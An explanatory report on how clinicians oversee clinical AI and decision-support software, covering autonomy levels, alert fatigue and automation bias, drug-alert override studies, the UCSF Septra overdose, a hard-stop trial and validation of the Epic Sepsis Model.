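# Human oversight of clinical AI that predicts risk and recommends the next step in care

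## How clinical AI moves from warning to action

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient information, warnings or recommendations about an individual patient's care. Hospitals have used simple forms for decades, such as a warning that two drugs on a prescription interact. Newer systems include predictive models, which use a patient's data to estimate the probability of a clinical event such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and language models, which can read a patient's notes and write a plan. Some of this software makes next-step recommendations, proposing a test, drug, dose or referral. A smaller group, which developers usually call AI agents, can also carry out part of the work, for example by entering an order in the electronic health record, the hospital's database of notes, results and orders.

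A clinician can oversee clinical AI by approving each output before it takes effect, monitoring the system while it runs, or checking its work afterwards. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, humans still substantially supervise current deployments of AI agents, and existing governance frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should change as software gains autonomy.

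### One patient, four outputs

A hypothetical 70-year-old man is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. His heart rate has risen slowly overnight and his kidney function is falling. The hospital runs a sepsis model on every inpatient.

At 6 a.m. a model estimates that a patient has an 18% chance of developing sepsis in the next twelve hours, and this risk score appears beside his name in the record. Nothing happens unless a nurse or doctor notices the score. They then have to decide whether it fits the patient's condition and what to do about it.

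Hospitals can also use the score to rank a worklist. A rapid-response nurse who covers 200 patients starts the shift with a list sorted by risk, and the patient is fourth on it. The nurse examines him and decides what to do, so a person still carries out all direct patient care, but the software now influences who gets seen early. The patient in ninetieth place may wait until the afternoon, though nobody decided that he in particular should wait.

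After the nurse's visit, the software recommends a broad-spectrum antibiotic at a dose reduced for his kidneys, along with blood cultures and a lactate test (a high lactate can mean that tissues are short of oxygen). The ward doctor now reviews this plan rather than making her own, changes what seems wrong and enters the orders.

Four hours later the software orders a repeat lactate test by itself, under a protocol that a hospital committee wrote and approved months before. Someone draws the man's blood, although no clinician has signed the order for this test. The ward doctor will act when the result comes back.

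Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026) argue in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* that clinical AI should move from warning to action because prediction alone is not care. Kidney disease needs reassessment and coordinated action over years, and a tool that leaves clinicians to interpret its output, choose the next step and carry it out by hand may even add to their workload. The article is a narrative review and a proposed design, so it argues that agents have an advantage over a plain risk score but does not measure that advantage.

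### Five autonomy levels

An autonomy level defines how far a system may carry out a given action without a person authorising that particular case. Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The table uses their names for the levels and adds ward examples as illustrations.

| Level | Name | For the ward patient | Who authorises the action in his case |
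|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The record shows a sepsis risk of 18% | A clinician, who decides on any action and enters it |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The software recommends an antibiotic | A clinician, who weighs the advice and enters the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software fills in the antibiotic order and holds it | A clinician, by signing that order |
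| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software orders a repeat lactate under a protocol | Nobody at the time; the hospital set the limits in advance |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software manages his sepsis care over several days and changes the plan as results arrive | Nobody at the time, and the range of actions can itself change |

A level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow. The sepsis software in the example works at A0, A1 and A3 in a single morning, so the product as a whole has no single level. The same action can also change level when the workflow changes. If the hospital decides to hold the repeat lactate order for a signature, the action drops from A3 to A2, even though the model is the same. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which deals with robots in clinical care, likewise warns that a single autonomy label can hide differences in what a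 machine can execute, what its AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without input, and who approves and overrides.

The worklist is harder to place. It advises on the order of visits, which looks like A1. Liu and Liu assign levels by who may execute an action and whether a person authorises the particular case, and they describe the software's influence on the decision separately, so a worklist can have a low level and still great influence. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts clinical tasks into four tiers and puts low-risk triage support, such as for stable outpatient referrals, in the most delegated one. The difference probably depends on whether a clinician eventually sees every patient. If so, the list is advice, but if a low rank means no visit, the software has in effect made the decision.

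Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A1, a doctor who accepts the advice must still choose the drug, type the dose and pick the route. At A2, the order already exists and the doctor releases it with one click. Liu and Liu require the authorisation at this point to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. "Informed" is the hardest requirement to meet, because a doctor can now sign without going through the reasoning, and can miss a wrong dose that she might have caught while typing.

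The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary, beyond which the software may act without anyone authorising the case at the time. Somebody must therefore decide in advance which patients the protocol covers, which tests it allows and when it stops, and a mistake in those limits affects every patient they cover. UpDoc, an outpatient product, seems to work in roughly this way. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, says the US Food and Drug Administration cleared UpDoc in 2025, and describes it as giving insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes within targets and limits that clinicians set. The patient takes the insulin, and the article says the system can withhold advice or send the patient for help.

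Other classifications divide the range differently. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places the critical transition, from advice to delegated execution, at Level 3 of a scale from L0 to L5. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a three-level scale. At Level 3, the highest, an agent runs a whole clinical workflow and calls a human only for exceptions. They write that no current system fully achieves this. A claim that a product is "Level 3" therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale it uses.

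None of this establishes which actions belong at which level. Thongprayoon and colleagues would let software monitor results, spot missing tests and draft documents automatically, require a clinician's confirmation for medication changes, and leave decisions such as starting immunosuppressive drugs to clinicians. They also require confirmation for suggested additional diagnostic tests, so the ward patient's repeat lactate might well need a clinician's confirmation after all. Pan and colleagues rule out letting AI make final diagnoses, select treatments, set chemotherapy doses or withhold urgent care on its own. Both groups give reasons for their proposals but have not tested how they affect outcomes. Liu and Liu say that independent evaluation must still establish whether different people would assign the same levels, and that some actions may belong at A1 or A2 indefinitely.

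Professional guidance also leaves the choice to the provider. The American Medical Association released a non-binding framework for clinical AI agents on October 13, 2026. Under the framework, providers should define what the AI may do and what oversight its safe use requires, and revisit both as evidence comes in (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*).

Classifying actions one at a time can also miss problems that arise from a sequence of actions. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (2026), by the same two researchers, Liu and Liu, gives the example of a hypothetical patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular clotting tests. The patient is travelling when a test falls due. An agent reschedules the test, continues the authorised dose, reports that the last result was in range and closes the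 task. A protocol might permit each of these steps. But if closing the task removes the only reminder, the test is still due and nobody is responsible for it, a problem that an A3 label on each action would not reveal.

### Review before, during and after the action

In prior review, a clinician approves or rejects each output before it takes effect. A2 builds this into the workflow. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes two workflows for tools in a supporting role. In a sequential workflow, the clinician makes an initial assessment before seeing the software's output. In a concurrent workflow, the output is available from the start. The sequential workflow presumably takes longer, but it gives the clinician her own opinion to compare with the software's.

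Live supervision means that a person watches the system and can interrupt it, without approving each step. A nurse at a monitoring desk might see the repeat lactate order and cancel it before anyone draws the blood. This works only if the nurse is watching and has time to act before the order takes effect. Liu and Liu, in their paper on recoverability, accept that reviewing every small action may be impractical and want people to focus on the consequential points. They add that an override button gives no real control once it is too late to make a correction.

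In retrospective review, a clinician checks all or a sample of the outputs after they have taken effect. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of an agent that handles prior authorisation, the request for an insurer's agreement to pay for a treatment. The agent interprets the clinical data, matches them to the insurer's criteria and submits the result. Any error reaches another organisation's system before anyone checks for it. The chapter treats the delay between action and discovery as the relevant safety variable. If the error is a needless lactate test, the ward patient has had an extra blood draw by the time someone discovers it a week later, whereas a wrong antibiotic dose may have damaged his kidneys by then. This is the practical reason *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends human oversight before high-consequence or irreversible actions.

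Review before action can also be ineffective. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, points out that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not by itself demonstrate effective oversight. The reviewer needs information, time, competence, independence and a practical way to stop the process. Adding a person also does not guarantee a better result than the person or the AI could reach alone. The Hindustan Times article cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians without it, but fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the human and the AI working separately.

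Escalation means handing a case to a person with more authority or skill, but clinicians and engineers tend to use the word for different events. A ward nurse escalates when a patient is at risk, for example by calling the intensive-care doctor when his blood pressure is dropping. Designers of AI systems often mean that the software passes a question to a human because its output is uncertain, for example when a laboratory result is missing or the patient is unlike those in the training data. Thongprayoon and colleagues want their agents to escalate for both reasons. Either reason can occur without the other. A missing result can make the output uncertain even though the patient is stable, and a patient who is obviously deteriorating needs help however certain the output is. The worst case is a patient in danger whom the model wrongly rates as safe with high confidence, because neither trigger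 in the software will fire. For both kinds of escalation, Liu and Liu's work on recoverability requires the person taking over to do more than acknowledge the alert. That person must also confirm the state of the case and accept responsibility for it.

### Measuring how often the warning is right

Whoever reviews the output needs to know how often the model is wrong, and whether its errors are missed cases or false alarms. A model that either flags a patient or does not can produce four results: true positives (flagged, has the condition), false positives (flagged, does not have it), false negatives (not flagged, has it) and true negatives (not flagged, does not have it).

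- Sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)
- Specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom the system leaves unflagged = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)
- Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

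Suppose that 50 of 1,000 inpatients develop sepsis. A model flags 40 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 patients without sepsis and correctly leaves the other 855 unflagged, a specificity of 90%. Of the 135 flagged patients, 40 have sepsis, so the positive predictive value is about 30%. About seven in ten alerts are false despite the high specificity because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 19 to 1. If 200 of 1,000 patients developed sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 67%. A positive predictive value measured in one hospital or ward therefore may not hold in another where sepsis is more or less common.

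The hospital can also change the model's alert threshold. If a lower threshold catches 45 of the 50 septic patients and wrongly flags 190 of the others, sensitivity rises to 90% and positive predictive value falls to 19%. The hospital finds five more septic patients but gets 95 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed case causes and on what staff do with the extra alarms, neither of which is included in the formulas for sensitivity and positive predictive value.

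Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients an 18% risk of sepsis, about 18 in 100 of them will develop it. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If a fault halved every probability, the nurse's worklist would keep the same order, but the ward patient's 18% would become 9% and might fall below the threshold for an alert. Good calibration is therefore essential for alerts and automatic orders that fire at a fixed probability, but not for a worklist.

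### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to alerts when many of them are false or unhelpful. If a sepsis alert has a positive predictive value of 30%, a nurse who answers ten alerts will find three cases of sepsis on average. After some weeks she may start closing alerts unread, including those for patients who do have sepsis. Thongprayoon and colleagues describe this problem in acute kidney injury, where traditional systems often send clinicians many non-specific notifications with no clear order of priority.

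Automation bias is over-reliance on automated suggestions, and it takes two forms. A doctor may follow wrong advice, for instance by signing a prepared antibiotic order whose dose ignores that morning's kidney result. She may also fail to act because no advice appears, for instance by waiting when a patient is confused and sweating but the screen shows no alert. In the first example above, ten of the 50 septic patients would get no alert.

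Alert fatigue leads staff to give the software's output too little weight and automation bias leads them to give it too much, so a remedy for one can make the other worse. If a hospital raises the alert threshold to cut false alarms, staff see fewer alerts and a larger share of them are true, which is a good reason to trust them. But the model now misses more septic patients, and staff who have learned to trust it are more likely to be reassured when there is no alert. If the hospital instead tries to prevent blind signing by making doctors type a reason each time they accept a recommendation, it adds interruptions, which busy people learn to get past quickly. For this reason, Pan and colleagues would keep mandatory pauses for high-risk decisions and use less disruptive cues elsewhere.

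They also want hospitals to monitor the override rate, the share of alerts or recommendations that clinicians decide not to follow. The rate is hard to interpret. A high rate may mean that the alerts are poor or that staff have stopped reading them, and a low one may mean that the advice is good or that nobody questions it any more. To find out which explanation is right, someone has to review individual cases and compare what the software proposed, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient.

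## Drug safety warnings: overrides and hard stops

Researchers have been counting overrides of drug warnings since at least 2000. The warnings come from the order-entry system, the part of the electronic health record in which a doctor prescribes. The doctor enters a drug, dose, unit, route and frequency. Before the order goes through, the software uses a table of rules to check it against the patient's other drugs, recorded allergies, age, weight and laboratory results. One rule might show a bleeding warning when a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who already takes warfarin. Another might compare the dose with a published maximum. Such a rule fires whenever the data match its conditions and, unlike a sepsis model, does not estimate a probability for the patient.

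A passive alert appears beside the order, and the doctor can ignore it. An interruptive alert opens a window, and to continue she must either change the order or override the warning, often selecting a reason from a menu. A hard stop blocks the order, and she cannot override it in the usual way. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and most of the alerts in them were interruptive.

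### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Two later reviews pooled studies of drug-drug interaction alerts only. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) found an average override rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, found an average of 79.8%. Rates vary so widely between studies that neither average would predict the rate in a particular hospital.

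In two Saudi hospitals, the software generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Staff overrode 95% of inpatient and outpatient alerts combined.

An override is justified if the order was right for the patient despite the warning. To judge this, reviewers read the patient's chart and apply criteria drawn from guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues list, reviewers judged at least 83% of allergy alert overrides justified. The share ranged from 0% to 84% for interaction alerts and from 12% to 87.5% for kidney function alerts. Differences in the criteria probably explain some of this spread. Two research teams with some of the same members both studied outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011, and one judged 12% of interaction alert overrides justified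 while the other judged 68.2% justified.

The higher figure comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which sampled 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. Even in this group, about two-thirds of the overrides were justified. The rest exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage.

Clinicians are right to override many alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, although the researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share across the whole system may be higher. The reasons clinicians select for an override give little indication of whether it was appropriate. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons, but Poly and colleagues point out that nothing confirmed that the monitoring took place.

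Harmful overrides are a minority in some settings, but they matter. In an intensive-care study in the same review, there were 16.5 definite or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

It is less clear that obeying more interaction alerts would protect patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined seven randomised trials and one cohort study, with 43,413 patients in all. The alerts had a modest effect on prescribing. The odds of the adverse interactions they targeted were 14% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher, so the studies cannot establish a benefit. Results were more favourable in the review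 of 69 studies, where nearly all the studies reported better prescribing and most of those that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit. That review covered more kinds of alert, and it found the evidence on outcomes compelling in the one study of dosing for kidney function, so interaction alerts may just be less effective than some other kinds.

### The UCSF overdose

In July 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease entered the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. Robert Wachter, then head of hospital medicine at UCSF, describes the case in the chapter *The Error* of his book *The Digital Doctor*. The boy was due to take one tablet of Septra, a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, but the order was for 38½ tablets, and he received about that many. UCSF (2015) rounds the number up to 39.

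The intended dose was 160 mg, or one tablet. The order screen accepted doses in milligrams or in milligrams per kilogram, and EyeWorld explains that it defaulted to milligrams per kilogram for children under 40 kg. The order therefore went in as 160 mg per kilogram. The published figures imply that the boy weighed about 38.5 kg, since 160 × 38.5 = 6,160 mg, or 38½ tablets.

According to a passage by Wachter that Slackfeed (2015) quotes, UCSF decided against maximum dose limits when it set up the software. Those limits would have greyed out doses several times higher than the published maximum. Instead, the screen showed a pop-up warning, and the order went ahead. The prescriber, a resident (a doctor in specialist training), saw such warnings constantly. Even an order for Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child set one off, Wachter writes in *The Doctor*, another chapter of the book.

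The order then went to a pharmacist. *The Pharmacist* explains that at UCSF a paediatric pharmacist had to sign off every order before it reached a nurse. The pharmacist approved this one. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that the system flagged the dose at each check and that a person kept the dose every time. According to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), the hospital's own analysis of the causes described the satellite pharmacy as too busy and open to distraction.

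According to Rough Type, a dispensing robot then filled the order exactly, collecting the 38½ tablets, binding them on half a dozen rings and sending them to the ward.

The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar floor. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016), she thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the screen confirmed a dose of 39 tablets. She gave them to the boy. Staff discovered the error only after he reported numbness and tingling. He later had a seizure but survived.

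The robot and the barcode scanner checked that the tablets matched the order, but not that the order was right for the patient. The scan therefore gave the nurse no new evidence about the dose she doubted, yet it reassured her, which is a clear case of automation bias. The pharmacist's approval probably reassured her too, since an unusual dose looks more deliberate once a specialist has approved it.

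The dose warning was correct, so a more accurate dose rule would not have helped. Fewer needless warnings on the same screens, or a dose limit that nobody could override, might have helped.

### A hard stop on warfarin and an antibiotic

A group at the University of Pennsylvania had already tested such a block on the same antibiotic, but to prevent an interaction with warfarin. Patients who take warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. They and their colleagues had published it the year before.

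The hospital's pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, but some clinicians went on prescribing the pair. In August 2006 the researchers randomly assigned 985 clinicians to a "nearly hard stop" and 986 to the existing phone calls. Almost all were resident doctors, and the rest were nurse practitioners. In the first group, ordering either drug for a patient who was on the other brought up a message that the software could not process the order. A clinician who wanted to add warfarin had to discontinue the antibiotic first. A clinician who urgently needed to order the antibiotic had to phone the pharmacy. Clinicians could bypass the block without a pharmacist only by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems, and they did so for seven alerts.

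The main measure was whether the clinician did not reorder the same drug within ten minutes. In the hard-stop group, clinicians did not reorder it after 57% of the 194 alerts. In the control group, the software recorded 148 orders that would have triggered the alert, and clinicians did not reorder the drug after 13.5% of them. After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the hard stop. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

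The researchers also looked each month for patients whose treatment the block had disrupted. They found four:

- One patient received the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic as preventive treatment, although it was appropriate.
- Two patients received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

The university's review board, which oversees the ethics of research on patients, judged these events serious enough to end the trial after about six of its planned seven months. At the start, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from the control group. A review of the four patients' records found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine says none of them was harmed.

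The alerts in the hard-stop group involved only 52 patients, so the block disrupted treatment for about one in 13 of them. The trial counted orders, and Strom and Schinnar say that finding out how many patients suffered an adverse event after receiving both drugs would require reviewing their records. Without that number, nobody can say whether the block prevented more harm than it risked. The board stopped the block because it could see the delays but not any bleeds the block may have prevented.

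### More alerts, fewer accepted

A hospital that cannot block most orders has to rely on staff reading its warnings, and whether they do may depend on how many they get. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the data included 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and diabetes tests, and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

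Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative fall in the share of reminders that clinicians accepted. If one clinician accepted 20% of reminders, a similar colleague who received one more per visit would accept about 14%, and one who received two more would accept about 10%. Separately, acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference to acceptance.

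These figures apply to care reminders. The pattern was similar for drug warnings, but the statistical evidence was weaker because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate could hardly fall. A clinician who had overridden a drug warning for a patient had a 99.9% chance of overriding the same warning again. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* also found that each additional alert made an override more likely, and suggests letting clinicians "snooze" a warning for a year.

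Ancker and colleagues distinguish two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians may have too much uninformative material to sort through, or they may grow used to a particular alert. If the second were the main cause, acceptance of a new alert should start high and then drop. Only one of six new reminders showed this pattern, and it was for flu vaccination, which patients increasingly get elsewhere as the season goes on. However, the study was observational, six reminders are a small sample, and the fading effect of the Pennsylvania hard stop fits the second explanation better. The study also cites an earlier review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the override rate.

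Removing irrelevant warnings helps somewhat. Ancker and colleagues mention one hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired such warnings. The 2024 review also found that overrides remained common even after hospitals had substantially cut the number of alerts.

### Filtering alerts with machine learning

A hospital can use software to decide which alerts are worth showing for a particular patient, instead of retiring a rule for everyone. Recent work on this is mostly single-site studies and prototypes rather than randomised trials. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) was a prospective, single-arm study of a machine-learning system called MedGuard in outpatient care, so it had no parallel control group. Its authors' affiliations include a company, AESOP Technology.

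The largest claimed effect comes from Sheba Medical Center in Israel, which uses a commercial system called MedAware. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware generated close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules, that its alerts were five times more clinically relevant, and that they caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure is probably a rate per alert. If so, the total number of changes fell by roughly nine-tenths. Some of the lost changes may have been pointless and others may have protected a patient, but a case study of this kind cannot show which. MedAware also finds problems that the rules miss. At two academic medical centres in Boston, the existing software would not have generated 68.2% of MedAware's alerts.

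Many filters learn from what clinicians did with past alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that these models can perpetuate poor decisions because they treat those responses as correct. The override studies show how serious this could be. If a third of the overrides in the training data were mistakes, the model would learn to hide some of the warnings that clinicians most needed to heed. The article instead proposes suppressing an allergy warning when the record shows that a patient with a listed allergy has since taken the drug without a reaction.

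Language models could find such evidence in free-text notes, but the article says that no existing study has tried them on patient-specific data to decide which alerts to suppress. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* reports that HELIOT, a prototype that reads free-text descriptions of past reactions, had better precision and recall than conventional allergy rules in a test on synthetic patients.

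Filtering also takes the decision to dismiss a warning away from the doctor. A doctor who overrides a warning has at least had the chance to read it, but nobody considers a suppressed warning for that patient unless the hospital later reviews a sample. The penicillin review describes software that goes further and suggests downgrading the allergy entry itself after the patient has tolerated a related drug. Downgrading the entry spares every later prescriber a false alarm if the entry was wrong, but removes a valid warning if the allergy is real.

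### When the rule is wrong for the patient

A simple calculation shows when a block is worth having. Let *p* be the share of blocked orders that are wrong for the patient, *H* the average harm if a wrong order goes through, and *D* the average harm from delaying a right one. If every wrong order would otherwise have gone through, the block does more good than harm when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently *p* > *D* / (*H* + *D*).

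If a wrong order does ten times as much harm as a delay, a hard stop is worthwhile when more than one in 11 of the orders it blocks is wrong. If the two harms are equal, more than half must be wrong. The share must be higher still if we count the wrong orders that an ordinary alert or a pharmacist would have caught anyway.

A block on Septra doses many times the published maximum is easy to justify. Hardly any patient needs 38 tablets at once, so *p* is close to one and the block seldom delays proper treatment. It is much less clear that the warfarin rule is justified, because Septra is the right drug for some patients on warfarin who have an infection, and three days without it could harm them as much as a bleed.

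Poly and colleagues recommend hard stops for interaction, kidney and geriatric alerts, because reviewers often judged overrides of these alerts inappropriate. The Pennsylvania trial is a reason for caution, since its hard stop was for a well-known and serious interaction. A type of alert with many inappropriate overrides can also have many justified ones. Among the frequent overriders in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a hard stop would have obstructed about two justified prescriptions for every unjustified one. Hard stops are therefore easier to justify for a single rule, such as one against an extreme dose, than for a whole type of alert.

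A wrong rule can harm patients even without a hard stop if staff follow it. In one case from the review of 69 studies, an alert was meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in cardiac surgery, and surgical infections rose after it was introduced. A doctor who recognises an exception can override an ordinary alert at once, but with a hard stop she has to contact someone else first. In Pennsylvania, doctors could phone a pharmacist, yet patients still went without treatment for up to three days. A hospital could keep each blocked order on a list until a named clinician either approves it or chooses another treatment, so that the patient is not left untreated.

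## The Epic Sepsis Model: missed cases and false alarms

Many sepsis alerts, unlike drug warnings, come from predictive models. Researchers have tested one of these models, the Epic Sepsis Model, unusually often. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 56% of US hospitals and health systems use software from the model's maker, Epic Systems.

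Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and a second in 2022. Most of the well-known criticism concerns the first. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version and more than 100 organisations still used the first, according to Epic figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

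### How a score becomes an alert

The first version is a penalised logistic regression. The software multiplies each input from the health record by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculates every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic set the weights with data from three health care organisations, using a penalty that kept the weights small so that the model would not learn quirks of the training data. The use of antibiotics as an input later caused problems.

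A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 on the second version does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The first version was also poorly calibrated.

The hospital then picks a threshold. For the first version, Epic suggested a value from 5 to 8, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). The committee in effect decided, for all future patients, how many false alarms staff should tolerate to catch one more case.

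### The 2021 validation at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) applied the first version of the model to 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The score reached 6 in 6,971 hospitalisations, but stayed below 6 in 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

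| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (score of 6 or more) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

- Sensitivity = 843 / 2,552 = 33%
- Specificity = 29,775 / 35,903 = 83%
- Positive predictive value = 843 / 6,971 = 12%

Staff would therefore have to evaluate about eight flagged patients (6,971 / 843) to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The absence of an alert was not very reassuring, because about 5% of unflagged hospitalisations involved sepsis, compared with just under 7% of all hospitalisations.

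The study also reports an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the probability that a randomly chosen hospitalisation with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. Unlike sensitivity, this measure does not depend on which threshold the hospital chose.

An alert is most useful when clinicians have not yet acted. In only 183 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, the model identified a patient who had not received antibiotics in time, or one such patient for every 38 alerts. An Epic spokesperson quoted by TechTarget cited the same patients in the model's favour, saying that in real-time use it would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

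Both readings are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how much harm a needless alert does. If all 843 true alerts are useful, alerting does more good than harm as long as the benefit of a useful alert is more than about seven times the harm of a needless one. If only the 183 are useful, the benefit must be more than 37 times the harm. Prompt treatment of sepsis can save a life and a quick look at a patient takes little time, so even a ratio of 37 might be acceptable at first. It becomes less acceptable once staff start closing alerts unread. The study also used past records, so it cannot show that an alert would have led to earlier antibiotics for any of the 183.

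### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic objected that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). The objection is weak because the threshold was within Epic's own suggested range, and with a higher one the model would have missed at least the two-thirds of cases it already missed. Changing the threshold also could not have improved the area under the curve.

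A later comparison with older scoring systems found much the same trade-off. According to EHRIntelligence's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness*, Epic's model was more accurate than the older scores at higher thresholds, but it missed more cases and gave later warnings. Epic took the study as evidence that its model was the most accurate of those tested. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, the company said that each organisation chooses its own threshold.

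Epic's other objection was that the Michigan researchers had left out the analysis and fine-tuning that a hospital needs to do before using the model. This argument is stronger, because later results for a locally trained version are much better, although that version also differs in other ways. Epic also rejected the claim that the model is secret. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes a representative who wrote that administrators at customer hospitals can see the full formula and its inputs. This lets customers check the model, but it doesn't help outside researchers who have no access to a customer's system.

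The main disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Doctors often cannot tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing, so researchers must apply a definition to the records afterwards. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and counted onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan researchers used a combination of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance criteria and diagnostic codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83.

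Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the university that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic and the researchers had defined the onset of sepsis differently. He objected to Epic's definition because billing practices vary between hospitals, and because a model trained on that definition learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

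### Alerts that come after the doctor has acted

Suppose a ward doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The antibiotic order raises the patient's score, which triggers an alert at 10:15. The patient formally meets the criteria for sepsis at 11:00, when a new laboratory result arrives. A conventional evaluation would count the alert as a correct warning 45 minutes ahead, although the doctor had acted before it appeared.

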